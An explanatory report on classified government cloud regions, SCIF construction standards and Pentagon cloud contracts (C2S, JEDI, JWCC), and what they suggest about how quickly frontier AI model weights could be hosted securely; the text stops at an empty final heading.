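# Classified and sovereign government clouds as precedents for secure AI hosting

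## What classified cloud regions are and what hosting a model in one could mean

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a commercial cloud company runs for government work at the Secret or Top Secret level. It is cut off from the internet and from the company's ordinary regions. American companies have built such regions since 2013, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft both operate them for military and intelligence agencies. Several other countries have bought sovereign clouds, whose data and operation stay under the control of the country's own law, staff or companies.

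Classified cloud regions matter to AI security because they already combine guarded buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff. A frontier AI model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, is an attractive target for theft, and a government that wanted to secure one quickly would probably look first at the secure computing it already has. Whether that would work depends a good deal on what "hosting" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

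### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them using a huge body of data until the model does its job well. The weights are stored as files, which run to terabytes for the largest models, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, singled out weights because they embody the data, algorithmic improvements and computing that make a model expensive to build. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the model had before training began, but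 may be able to infer it from the weights.

A single leaked copy is enough for a developer to lose control of a model, because nobody can recall it. A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machines. RAND noted that by 2024 at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked permanently. A model is therefore only as safe as its least secure copy. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among 38 routes to theft and points out that such a copy undoes otherwise comprehensive security.

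### Regions and air gaps

A commercial cloud region is a set of data centers in one part of a country whose computing power customers rent. Providers usually divide a region into availability zones that fail independently, so a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. Classified clouds follow the same plan, with data centers at several sites rather than one. AWS describes its Top Secret cloud as several zones spread over multiple regions, with complete physical and network isolation and support staff who are cleared US citizens. Microsoft has three Secret regions, each more than 500 miles from the others, according to its compliance page *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

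An air gap is the absence of any connection between a system and outside networks. To move data across one, a person copies it to a removable device and carries it over, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. Cloud companies and officials often use the term more loosely. For example, a Secret region has no path to the internet, but its users reach it through SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret data. Even a true air gap makes theft harder but does not rule it out. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the routes to theft.

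### Classification and Impact Levels

The United States classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence material is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which people may handle only in a specially built and accredited space called a SCIF.

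The Defense Department has a separate scale of Impact Levels for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets out the scale in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). There is no Level 1 or 3. Level 2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, and Level 5 covers any of it that needs more protection, as well as unclassified national security systems. Level 6, or IL6, covers classified information up to Secret.

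Moving from IL5 to IL6 changes the physical requirements. According to Microsoft, IL6 data must be kept on dedicated infrastructure, in a facility approved for classified processing, within a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet. Federal customers may share machines if software keeps them separate, but customers outside the federal government need physically separate equipment. A private AI developer therefore could not simply rent part of an IL6 region for its own research. AWS does sell Secret-level service to organizations outside government, including the defense industry, but only if they hold a clearance.

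"IL7" is less clearly defined. DISA's guide stops at Secret and refers missions above that level to other policies. An earlier edition had a section on cloud services beyond Level 6, which the agency removed "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*, that edition's change log. The label is still used. When the Pentagon announced in May 2026 that it had cleared eight companies' AI for IL6 and IL7 networks, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. For its Top Secret cloud, AWS instead cites ICD 503, the intelligence directive under which officials assess and authorize information systems.

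### RAND's five security levels

Impact Levels sort the government's information by sensitivity. A company's model weights are not government information to begin with, and an Impact Level is no direct measure of how long a region would hold out against a spy service that wanted them. RAND built its own scale for that purpose, and defined each level by the attacker that a system can probably defeat:

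- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
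- **SL5:** most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which manage only a handful.

The two scales overlap in places but don't correspond level by level. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI material, but it also includes many other requirements, such as a completely isolated network, severe limits on hardware and software suppliers, and eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Its experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest ones.

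### Three things "hosting frontier weights" can mean

**A government copy (case A)** is a copy of a model that runs for officials inside a classified region while the developer keeps its own copies. The clearest example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived there in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of the company's o3 model. By late August the model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, for researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI had promised that researchers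 with security clearances would advise on safety. OpenAI also kept selling o3 to the public from its own servers, so a spy could try to steal the weights from OpenAI instead of Los Alamos.

**An emergency move (case B)** would bring every copy of a newly trained dangerous model, and the work on it, into a secure site. No developer has announced such a move, so this example is partly hypothetical. It could reasonably start with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can rapidly find weaknesses across computer networks. In June 2026, Anthropic was extending early access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). That program controlled who could use the model, which is separate from where its weights were stored.

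If Anthropic and the government had instead decided that no copy of the model should remain outside a site that met classified standards, they would have had to find every copy and move or destroy it. That would have included the copies on machines that served users, the backups, the intermediate versions saved during training and any variants researchers had made. The same would have applied to the training code and methods, since a rival could use them to build a similar model. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and leave with. The engineers would also have had to work inside the site or stop working on the model.

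**A secure training campus (case C)** is a site built to classified standard and large enough to train frontier models, so that the weights are created inside the secure site. The nearest official example is a plan called for in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. It gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for national security computing. The roadmap is to include advanced AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" for next-generation systems "operating at scale", if Congress provides the money. The wording leaves open whether those facilities would train models or only run them. The memorandum also tells agencies to seek partnerships with willing companies, which may cover vetting staff and strengthening data center security. This suggests that a developer's existing site could instead be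 upgraded to classified standard.

Successfully hosting a government copy of a model is weak evidence that an emergency move would work. Los Alamos received a finished model and put it to use. It did not have to find OpenAI's other copies, shut down a commercial service or bring a research team on site. RAND divides the settings where a model needs protection into training, research, internal deployment, public service over the internet, and installation at another organization's premises. A government copy involves only the last of these, while an emergency move has to deal quickly with every place the model already is.

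Venado is also weak evidence about a training campus, mostly because of its scale. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU-year is one AI chip working for a year), so training it would have occupied all of Venado for very roughly a year, or somewhat less if its chips are faster than the ones OpenAI used. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a machine that can easily run a model for three laboratories can still be far too small to train the next one.

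A campus would make an emergency move much easier, perhaps unnecessary, but only if it were already built. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for training on an air-gapped network, that developers cannot add the necessary facilities at short notice. Even with a campus, a developer that wanted to sell the model would have to keep copies somewhere less isolated, where customers could reach them.

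### Where the time goes

News coverage tends to call a region or model "approved", which can refer to any of several decisions. Facility accreditation is official approval of a building or room for classified work. An authorization to operate (ATO) is an official's written acceptance of the risk of running a given information system. A personnel clearance is the government's decision that a person may access classified information.

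A project can have an accredited facility, authorized software or cleared staff without having the other two. In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, and the defense contractor Leidos announced plans to run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. The accreditation covers the rooms, but it does not authorize the software that will run in them or clear the engineers who will maintain it. Similarly, when the Pentagon made its announcement in May 2026, some of the eight companies were still finalizing contract details, according to Breaking Defense, and the department did not say when their models would be available.

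Five delays should therefore be measured separately. The contract delay is the time it takes a government and a company to agree on the work and sign. The building delay covers finding or constructing a site, supplying it with power and getting it accredited. The authorization delay lasts until an official accepts the risk of the system, and the clearance delay lasts until enough of the people who will run and use it may lawfully do so. The computing-capacity delay is the wait for enough AI chips for the model's work to be installed and running inside the secure boundary. Some of these delays can overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. Projects also differ in how much is already in place when they start. When the briefcases arrived, Los Alamos already had a weapons laboratory and a supercomputer built the year before, so its few months from delivery to classified use are a poor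 guide to how long the job would take on an empty lot.

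## How long the American regions took: AWS, Microsoft and the JWCC contract

AWS and Microsoft have opened at least six regions, or groups of regions, for Secret and Top Secret government work since 2014. Their dates are the best public evidence of how long such projects take, though they are less informative than they seem. The table gives the earliest public date for each project, either a contract or an announcement, and the date service began.

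| Region | Contract or announcement | Start of service | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret, first region | Contract won January 2013 | August 2014 | 19 |
| AWS Secret, first region | Same contract; announced November 2017 | November 2017 | 58 from contract, 0 from announcement |
| Azure Government Secret | Announced October 2017 | By August 2021 | 46 at most |
| Azure Government Top Secret | Announced December 2020 | August 2021 | 8 |
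| AWS Top Secret, second region | Announced December 2021 | December 2021 | 0 |
| AWS Secret-West | Announced June 2025 | By June 2026 | Under 13 |

Only the first row comes close to measuring a whole project. Most of the others count from the company's public announcement, which usually comes after construction has begun. AWS announced its first Secret region and its second Top Secret region as they opened, so the interval for both is zero even though the data centers took time to build.

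Microsoft's eight months for Azure Government Top Secret were probably also the last part of a longer project. On the day the service opened, Microsoft had several geographically separate regions, an authorization to operate for the infrastructure, accredited facilities and more than 60 cloud services. It is unlikely that the company started all of that only the previous December.

The 58 months for the first AWS Secret region, by contrast, is probably too high as an estimate of build time. The region came under the same contract as the Top Secret one, but the intelligence agencies got their Top Secret region first, and AWS may not have spent the next three years building the Secret one. The time for Azure Government Secret is even less certain. The service had more than 35 services when Microsoft announced its IL6 authorization and a third region, and 73 by August 2021, so it had probably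 been running for a good while by then. The 46 months is therefore a loose upper limit.

The Washington Times (2025) reported on June 10, 2025 that Amazon would open the AWS Secret-West region that year. AWS was selling space in the region to contractors by June 2026, according to SecurityBrief, but it may have opened months earlier.

### Amazon's contract with the CIA

In 2012 the CIA asked for bids to supply cloud computing to the US intelligence agencies under a contract called Commercial Cloud Services (C2S). AWS won the $600 million contract in January 2013 (Greene, *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract*, 2013), though longtime government contractors such as IBM had looked like the probable winners. AWS had bid more than IBM and was better known for renting servers to companies like Netflix and Airbnb.

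IBM protested to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts. IBM argued that the CIA had not evaluated its bid properly, and the office agreed in part. The CIA reopened the competition, with new bids due on August 16, 2013. Amazon bid again, but in July it also sued to stop the second round. The court ruled for Amazon in October. The new cloud started going live in August 2014 (Darrow, 2015, *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud*).

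For at least seven of the 19 months, therefore, the CIA couldn't be sure who its contractor would be, or for about nine if the dispute ended with the court's ruling. That left AWS roughly ten to twelve months to install the cloud and get it approved. The engineering could have taken somewhat longer, since AWS may have kept designing during the dispute, but it probably couldn't have installed much equipment on CIA property while the contract was in doubt.

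Two advantages helped AWS finish in ten to twelve months, which is fast. The first was the site. Greene reported that the deal called for AWS to manage a private data center owned by the CIA. AWS had never before put the servers for a customer's computing on that customer's premises, but doing so spared it the search for a secure site. The second was a working product to copy. Rama explained in *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* that the Top Secret region essentially replicated AWS's public cloud inside a guarded building. A government that already owned a suitable building might be able to repeat this with an AI company's software, but C2S would be a poor guide for a government that had to construct the building first.

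"Going live" was also a modest milestone. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was the first of 17 agencies to put an application in the new cloud. Almost a year after the cloud opened, a security engineer at the defense contractor Raytheon said at an event that autoscaling, which turns machines on and off as demand changes, was still causing trouble, and expected fixes within six months. A National Security Agency (NSA) official said at the same event that the cloud was helping agencies "stuck in heritage systems" to start moving.

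The NSA's own move took much longer. More than ten years after the C2S award, its chief information officer, Scott Fear, said the agency was "three, maybe four years" into moving its capabilities to Amazon's cloud. Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to 'phenomenal partnership'* reports that AWS was doing this work under a separate $10 billion contract, and that the NSA was still bringing new data centers online. An AI developer would not have decades of old systems to shift, as the NSA did, but moving its research into a classified region would also mean moving software, habits and people. The region's opening date is little guide to how long that takes.

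### From JEDI to JWCC

For much of the decade after C2S, AWS was the only commercial provider that met the intelligence agencies' requirements for Top Secret data. In 2020 the CIA introduced competition through a successor called C2E, under which AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM compete for individual orders. The CIA's draft *C2E CSP Statement of Work* (2020) has an appendix on "ascension strategy" for the providers. The appendix's title suggests that the agency expected some companies to win a place first and reach the higher classification levels later.

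The Pentagon wanted a single provider, as the CIA had in 2013. In September 2017 the deputy secretary of defense told the department to speed up its move to the cloud. This led to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion. By April 2018 officials had answered 1,030 questions about the planned contract and were inviting more (Bur, 2018, *Pentagon updates its JEDI cloud solicitation*). Microsoft won in October 2019. Amazon sued, a judge halted the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

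That same month the department announced the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which would have several winners. It issued the solicitation on November 19, 2021 and signed on December 7, 2022, according to the AWS copy of the contract, Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022). The winners were AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The department had originally planned to start on June 30, 2022, about five months earlier.

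Lopez (2022) reported in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* that John Sherman, then the department's chief information officer, said the work from announcement to award took 17 months. Counting from the 2017 order, the Pentagon took almost 63 months to get a department-wide cloud contract covering Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work.

Companies kept building during the contract delays. Azure Government Top Secret opened in August 2021, a month after the Pentagon cancelled JEDI and 16 months before the JWCC award. By then Microsoft had other possible customers, including the agencies that buy through C2E, and it presumably expected the Pentagon to buy from somebody eventually. A company with enough money and a good chance of a sale can build before it has a contract, so the contract delay and the building delay overlap.

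### The deadlines after award

JWCC set dates by which each company had to offer service at each level. They appear in the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, which describes the work the companies agreed to do:

- **At award:** unclassified services at Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5, from at least two data centers.
- **Within 60 days (February 5, 2023):** Secret services at IL6, from at least two data centers.
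- **Within 180 days (June 5, 2023):** Top Secret services, including those for SCI, from at least two data centers.
- **Within 18 months (June 2024):** at least three data centers at every level, two of them at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids.

Building a pair of Secret data centers takes longer than 60 days, so the deadlines make sense only for companies that already had classified regions or were close to finishing them, and they don't indicate how long construction takes. Each company also needed at least an interim Top Secret facility clearance before it could receive the award.

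A company could meet its deadline before anyone was allowed to use the service. By day 60 or day 180, it had to have its offerings ready and to have handed over all the documents an official needed to authorize them. The department could start using the offerings "immediately upon" authorization, but those clauses set no deadline for the official to authorize them.

After delivering a classified service, companies had up to a further 180 days to provide the cross-domain solutions that customers would use, which are controlled devices or systems for passing data between networks at different classification levels. For Top Secret, that could mean almost a year after the award. The delay matters for AI because someone has to bring a model, and each later version of it, into the region from outside.

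AWS and Microsoft already had Secret and Top Secret regions when they signed the JWCC contract. Google did not announce until April 2024, 16 months after the award, that it was authorized to host Secret and Top Secret work for the intelligence agencies and Top Secret work for the Defense Department. Oracle seems to have been authorized for Top Secret work earlier, in 2023. Either company may have submitted its paperwork on time and then waited for approval. The contract also allowed companies to request exceptions to some requirements.

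At the time of the award, Sherman said that JWCC "brings us cloud computing at all three security classification levels". This fairly described the contract as a whole, but not every company in it could offer all three levels on the day they signed. Similarly, an AI developer could easily hold a contract for classified work well before it has an approved place to run its models.

### What the Pentagon has bought

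JWCC has a ceiling of $9 billion, which all four companies share. The government promised each of them only $100,000. Any further revenue depends on task orders, the individual purchases that military offices make under the contract.

In 2025, when task orders had reached $2.7 billion, Pentagon cloud official George Lamb said about 50 percent was for unclassified work, 30 percent for classified work (presumably Secret) and 10 percent for Top Secret (MeriTalk, 2025). These figures leave 10 percent unaccounted for. Total orders had passed $3.9 billion by the end of that fiscal year, according to MeriTalk.

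By Lamb's figures, Top Secret orders came to about $270 million over more than two years, even though the Pentagon at first had to use JWCC only for Top Secret work. That is not much more than the training cost RAND cited for Google's Gemini Ultra. The comparison is crude, since intelligence agencies also buy through C2E and the NSA has its own contract. Still, it suggests the Pentagon has been buying Top Secret cloud on a much smaller scale than frontier developers buy computing. A region sized for Top Secret customers probably doesn't have room for a frontier training run.

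The department has formally committed less money than the total value of its orders. As of September 2026 it had obligated about $1 billion, including $564 million to AWS and $291 million to Microsoft, with Google and Oracle sharing the remaining 17 percent, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). The gap probably exists because an order can cover several years of service that the government pays for as it goes.

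### JWCC Next

The Pentagon began work on a successor, JWCC Next, in 2024. MeriTalk reported that in August 2025 DISA planned to ask for bids between January and March 2026 and make an award early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. DISA published a draft solicitation for the largest cloud companies on May 20, 2026. By August it expected to issue the final version on August 24, according to Washington Technology's *DISA sets release date for follow-on cloud solicitation* (2026). The final version came out in early September, more than five months after the original window closed.

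The Pentagon has split JWCC's successor, now called the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, in two. The Core contract is for US-based hyperscale providers, the few companies that run clouds on a global scale. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports that this contract has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years and covers every classification level from Unclassified to Top Secret/SCI. Bids were due on October 6, 2026.

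A companion contract, Premier, will cover software, smaller cloud companies and startups. DISA expects to ask for bids in early 2027 and make awards in the third quarter of that year. Premier will include computing from companies other than the hyperscalers, so it looks like the natural contract for a specialist AI cloud such as CoreWeave to bid on.

AI has a larger role in the new contract than in the old one. The May draft included AI services at every classification level and support for model training as well as deployment, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026). DISA planned to start awarding contracts in 2027. The delay need not interrupt service, because the department can extend the present contract until December 2027. But it shows that even a buyer with four suppliers and an existing contract to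 use as a model needs about three years to replace that contract.

### Opening the Secret cloud to companies

All of these contracts let the government buy computing for its own work. Defense contractors generally had to build and maintain their own machines for their own classified work, according to Intelligence Community News' *AWS launches Secret Cloud for Industry*. On June 30, 2026, AWS began offering them space in its Secret cloud through a service called AWS Secret Cloud for Industry.

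The service is open to cleared defense contractors, research institutions and other organizations in the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government oversees private organizations that handle classified information. Amazon named the weapons maker Northrop Grumman as the first to run classified work on it, and set aside up to $20 million to help defense companies get started. Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public sector business, said the service would cut the time to set up a classified environment from months to days, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026).

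The wait of "days" applies only to a customer that already has its clearance, in a region that AWS has already built and the government has already approved. MeriTalk reported that AWS had also spent several years working on the service with DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees cleared companies.

The terms of JWCC may help explain why this took so long. A company needs approval from the proper authority before it lets anyone outside the Defense Department use its classified JWCC equipment, and it also needs approval to move that equipment to a different classification level. AWS couldn't offer contractors this service until more than eight years after it opened its first Secret region in 2017. It may not have been trying for all of that time, but for at least some of it AWS had the machines without permission to use them this way.

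As an organization, an AI developer could quite possibly become a customer. AWS's description of the service doesn't restrict it to traditional arms makers. The developer would have to join the industrial security program, which requires a facility clearance and a government reason to have one. Developers that already do classified work for the Pentagon are the most likely to qualify.

It is less clear that the developer's weights would qualify. AWS offers the service for classified workloads, and a commercial model's weights are unclassified unless the government decides otherwise. If a developer adapted a model for the military using Secret data, the adapted version would fit the service well, but the original model, trained on public and licensed data and sold to everyone, probably would not.

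AWS and the government might agree to take the original weights anyway, since a classified system can hold unclassified files. The developer would then need cleared staff to work on the weights. If it also kept a copy outside for ordinary customers, the copy inside would be just another government copy, which would help the developer's defense business but do little to secure the model.

Companies can also connect to the AWS Top Secret cloud through Westway Services, an AWS partner whose facilities include sites in St. Louis, Missouri, and Aurora, Colorado. A company that does this doesn't have to build its own infrastructure to get access, but it still has to meet the requirements of a government mission. The service is therefore a way for suppliers to reach their government customers, not a general storage service for valuable secrets.

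### Procurement, litigation and engineering

Procurement and litigation caused most of the delay that can be dated from public records. Disputes took up seven to nine of the 19 months between the CIA's first award and the start of service. The Pentagon took almost 63 months to get from its 2017 order to a signed contract, then gave companies six months to offer Top Secret service. If a company met that deadline, contracting took up about 90 percent of the total time.

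The public dates exaggerate the share of time spent on contracts, so they do not show that engineering is only 10 percent of the job. The Pentagon could set a six-month deadline because AWS and Microsoft had already done the building, at times they have not made public. Procurement produces public records such as solicitations, protests and court filings, while companies have good reasons to keep quiet about building classified data centers.

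The best available estimate of the rest comes from C2S, which took ten to twelve months after the dispute ended, including approval and installation. The customer supplied the premises and the supplier copied a product it already sold, so for a new site that figure is more plausibly a minimum than an average. In 2013 and 2014 AWS was also installing ordinary cloud servers, which need far less power and cooling than a large cluster of modern AI chips.

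The JWCC contract took five years to put in place, but an emergency would perhaps remove nearly all of that delay for a government copy of a model. The Pentagon already has contracts with four companies that sell classified computing, and a military office can place an order without starting a new industry-wide competition. When JWCC began, the companies had to be ready to compete for orders within 15 days and to accept them within 30. They must also be able to make urgent security changes to their infrastructure within eight hours of being told to.

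An emergency move of all a developer's copies fits the contract less well. JWCC exists to serve the Defense Department, and a developer that wanted to continue its own research inside a JWCC region would need approval as an outside user. The contract also excludes migration services, which it defines as moving an application or data from one infrastructure or platform to another. The Pentagon could rent the space under JWCC but would have to pay for the move another way.

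Copying the files would be easier than quickly buying enough computing capacity at the destination for the developer to keep working. JWCC required each company to explain how it would transfer from 100 gigabytes to 100 exabytes of data out of its cloud, and the weights of even a very large model take up a few terabytes, near the bottom of that range. Raising the contract's ceiling would let the department spend more, but it would not put more AI chips in a classified region.

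A secure training campus would gain the least from existing contracts. The government could sign for one quickly by choosing a company without a competition, though it would risk a protest like IBM's. The campus would still have to be built, and the classified cloud regions offer no complete timetable for construction. The companies' experience with JEDI suggests that a company could save time by taking the risk of starting early. Microsoft had a Top Secret region ready in 2021 because it built before the Pentagon had settled on a contract.

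## The buildings: secure-facility standards, construction and power

Cloud companies say little about how they built their classified data centers, but the standards for such buildings are public. The standards seem designed for offices, since many of the rules concern conversations, windows and whether screens are visible from the doorway. A large AI data center has to meet the same rules while using as much electricity as a city and removing nearly all of that energy as heat.

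The main American rule is ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires an official to accredit such a facility (a SCIF) before anyone uses it for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Secret and Top Secret information needs a SCIF only if it is also SCI, as NAVFAC (2024), the Navy's construction command, notes. A Secret cloud region can therefore use a simpler secure room, while a Top Secret region that accepts SCI must meet the full SCIF standard.

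A developer's weights are not SCI, so ICD 705 would bind the developer only if the government classified the weights as SCI or wrote the standard into a contract. ICD 705 is still the obvious standard to plan around, and Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of their SL5 draft on it.

### What the standard asks of a data hall

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the working details. To meet the specification, builders must enclose the data hall, the room that holds the servers, in a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling. The walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling so that nobody can climb over them above the ceiling tiles.

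The required strength of the walls depends partly on whether staff lock classified material in approved containers when they go (closed storage) or leave it out (open storage). Servers run all night with data on their drives, so a data hall would presumably count as open storage unless cleared staff were always there.

Open storage normally requires steel mesh or plywood inside the walls. The accrediting official can accept a plainer wall if the site has "security in depth", meaning outer layers that make it likely someone will notice an intruder before they reach the SCIF. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify, and most large data centers have one. The plainer wall is three layers of gypsum board on ordinary studs with sound-deadening fill, which any competent contractor could build.

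The rules for doors and alarms are also manageable. A SCIF has one main entrance, with an approved combination lock and an access control device. All other doors in the shell need alarms, and motion sensors must cover the areas an intruder could reasonably reach. For open storage, guards must respond within five minutes, or within 15 if the site has security in depth. The limit for closed storage is 15 minutes. Each separately monitored part of the alarm system may produce no more than one false alarm in 30 days. That limit could be hard to meet in a hall with hundreds of sensors, but the operator can divide the system into more parts.

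Soundproofing matters less in a data hall than in an office. Cofer and Rau (2022), in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, explain that at the basic rating, a listener outside can faintly hear loud speech but not understand it. An opening of 1 percent around a door can let through half the sound. But an official can declare a room a non-discussion area, which exempts its doors from the acoustic rules. A data hall is a good candidate because few people would choose to meet in a room with thousands of cooling fans.

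Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and can leak signals along wires and pipes. An eavesdropper may be able to recover data from these signals. The government calls protection against this TEMPEST. A specialist reviews the plans for each sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) and decides what protection it needs, based on its location, its equipment and how much sensitive information it will process. Cofer and Rau warn that officials will not accredit a facility that omits a required TEMPEST measure.

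Cables between buildings need protection too. An operator can encrypt the traffic or run the cable through a protected distribution system, such as a hardened or alarmed conduit. Cofer and Rau advise designers to put the encryption equipment inside the secure space or against a shared wall, so that no cable carrying unencrypted traffic has to leave the space.

### Where size and heat make it harder

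Cooling is probably the hardest part of the standard for an AI data center to meet. Under the specification, any vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of letter paper, generally needs fixed bars or a grille, with a port for inspecting them. An office has a handful of such openings.

If a hall draws 100 megawatts and is cooled by outside air that warms by 10°C as it passes through, it needs more than 8,000 cubic meters of air per second. Even at 10 meters per second, that much air would require over 800 square meters of openings. It would make more sense to keep the air inside the shell and carry the heat out in water. With the same 10°C rise, about 2.4 metric tons of water would have to cross the perimeter each second. The pipes would take up far less wall than air ducts, but metal pipes can carry signals out of the building, so the TEMPEST specialist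 may ask for each one to be grounded or to have a non-conducting section.

The specification also recommends that electrical utilities enter a SCIF at a single point, whereas data center operators like to have several feeds in case one fails. Pipes and cables that serve other areas can't pass through the SCIF unless the accrediting official approves. This makes it hard to turn a few rows of an existing hall into a SCIF, because the neighboring rows' power and cooling may run through them.

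Shielding a very large room is also difficult, since every pipe, duct and cable is a possible leak. But a large site has the advantage of distance. The specification calls for shielding where signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area the operator can inspect and control. A fenced campus in open country can have a lot of controlled ground around its buildings, while a SCIF in a downtown office tower may share a wall with another tenant. The specialist might therefore require less shielding per building at a remote campus, though this would depend on a classified threat assessment.

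The shielding rules may soon become stricter. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a builder's guide, describes new rules under which a SCIF's shell must weaken radio signals by at least 40 decibels, letting through at most one ten-thousandth of their power. *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), by the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, also describes tougher shielding rules as already adopted.

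Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government withdrew its demand for plans showing how existing sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) would comply. The 2021 specification still governs, but a revision is coming and will apply to accredited facilities too. Designers of new campuses would be sensible to allow for heavier shielding now, because adding it later means opening up the walls.

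### From sponsor to accreditation

Accreditation begins long before there is a building to inspect. For a company's SCIF in the United States, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company finds a government sponsor. Adamo Security's *An overview of what’s required for the construction*, by a firm that builds SCIFs, explains that the sponsor shows why the company needs access to classified information, usually through a contract, and advises on the design.
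2. The planners assess the site and its risks. They have to identify who occupies the neighboring buildings, and may need extra protection if certain foreign governments have diplomats nearby. They also start a construction security plan, which covers how they will protect the project from the first drawings to the finished building.
3. The sponsor obtains concept approval. For military projects, this certifies that the need is real and that no existing SCIF could meet it. SAME's *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers, puts this step after the risk assessment and before the request for construction bids.
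4. Designers draw up the building, and the TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans. The accrediting official must approve the construction security plan before anyone awards the construction contract.
5. The contractor builds, while a site security manager inspects the work and reports any violation of the plan to the accrediting official within three business days.
6. The site security manager submits a detailed checklist of the finished facility, along with the alarm test results, and the official decides whether to accredit it.

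The construction crew does not need security clearances. Inside the United States, the specification calls for American companies using citizens or permanent residents, though the accrediting official can allow others with extra safeguards. Cofer and Rau note that domestic projects don't require the cleared guards and surveillance technicians that the government uses at overseas sites. These looser requirements help considerably because a large data center needs thousands of construction workers.

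The specification tells planners to coordinate security with the accrediting official before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. This sequence is less helpful to a developer in a hurry that already has a data center. The developer did all of this without an accrediting official, so it would have to show afterwards that the building meets the standard, or change it until it does.

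Companies sometimes build before they have a sponsor. Adamo Security's *A look at the build-on-risk model* describes companies that copy the walls and shielding of an accredited SCIF in the same building and count on the accrediting official to accept the second one, though officials don't have to agree. The firm adds that the government sometimes sponsors a facility before finalizing a contract so that construction can start. Microsoft took a similar risk on a larger scale with its Top Secret region.

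Officials have some ways to get a secure space sooner. The head of an intelligence agency can waive parts of the standard for a documented mission need, but whoever grants the waiver may not also accredit the building. A temporary secure working area needs no special construction, but staff may use it for SCI for less than 40 hours a month and may not store SCI there. It would therefore be little use for a server that runs all day with a model in its memory.

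### How long it takes and what it costs

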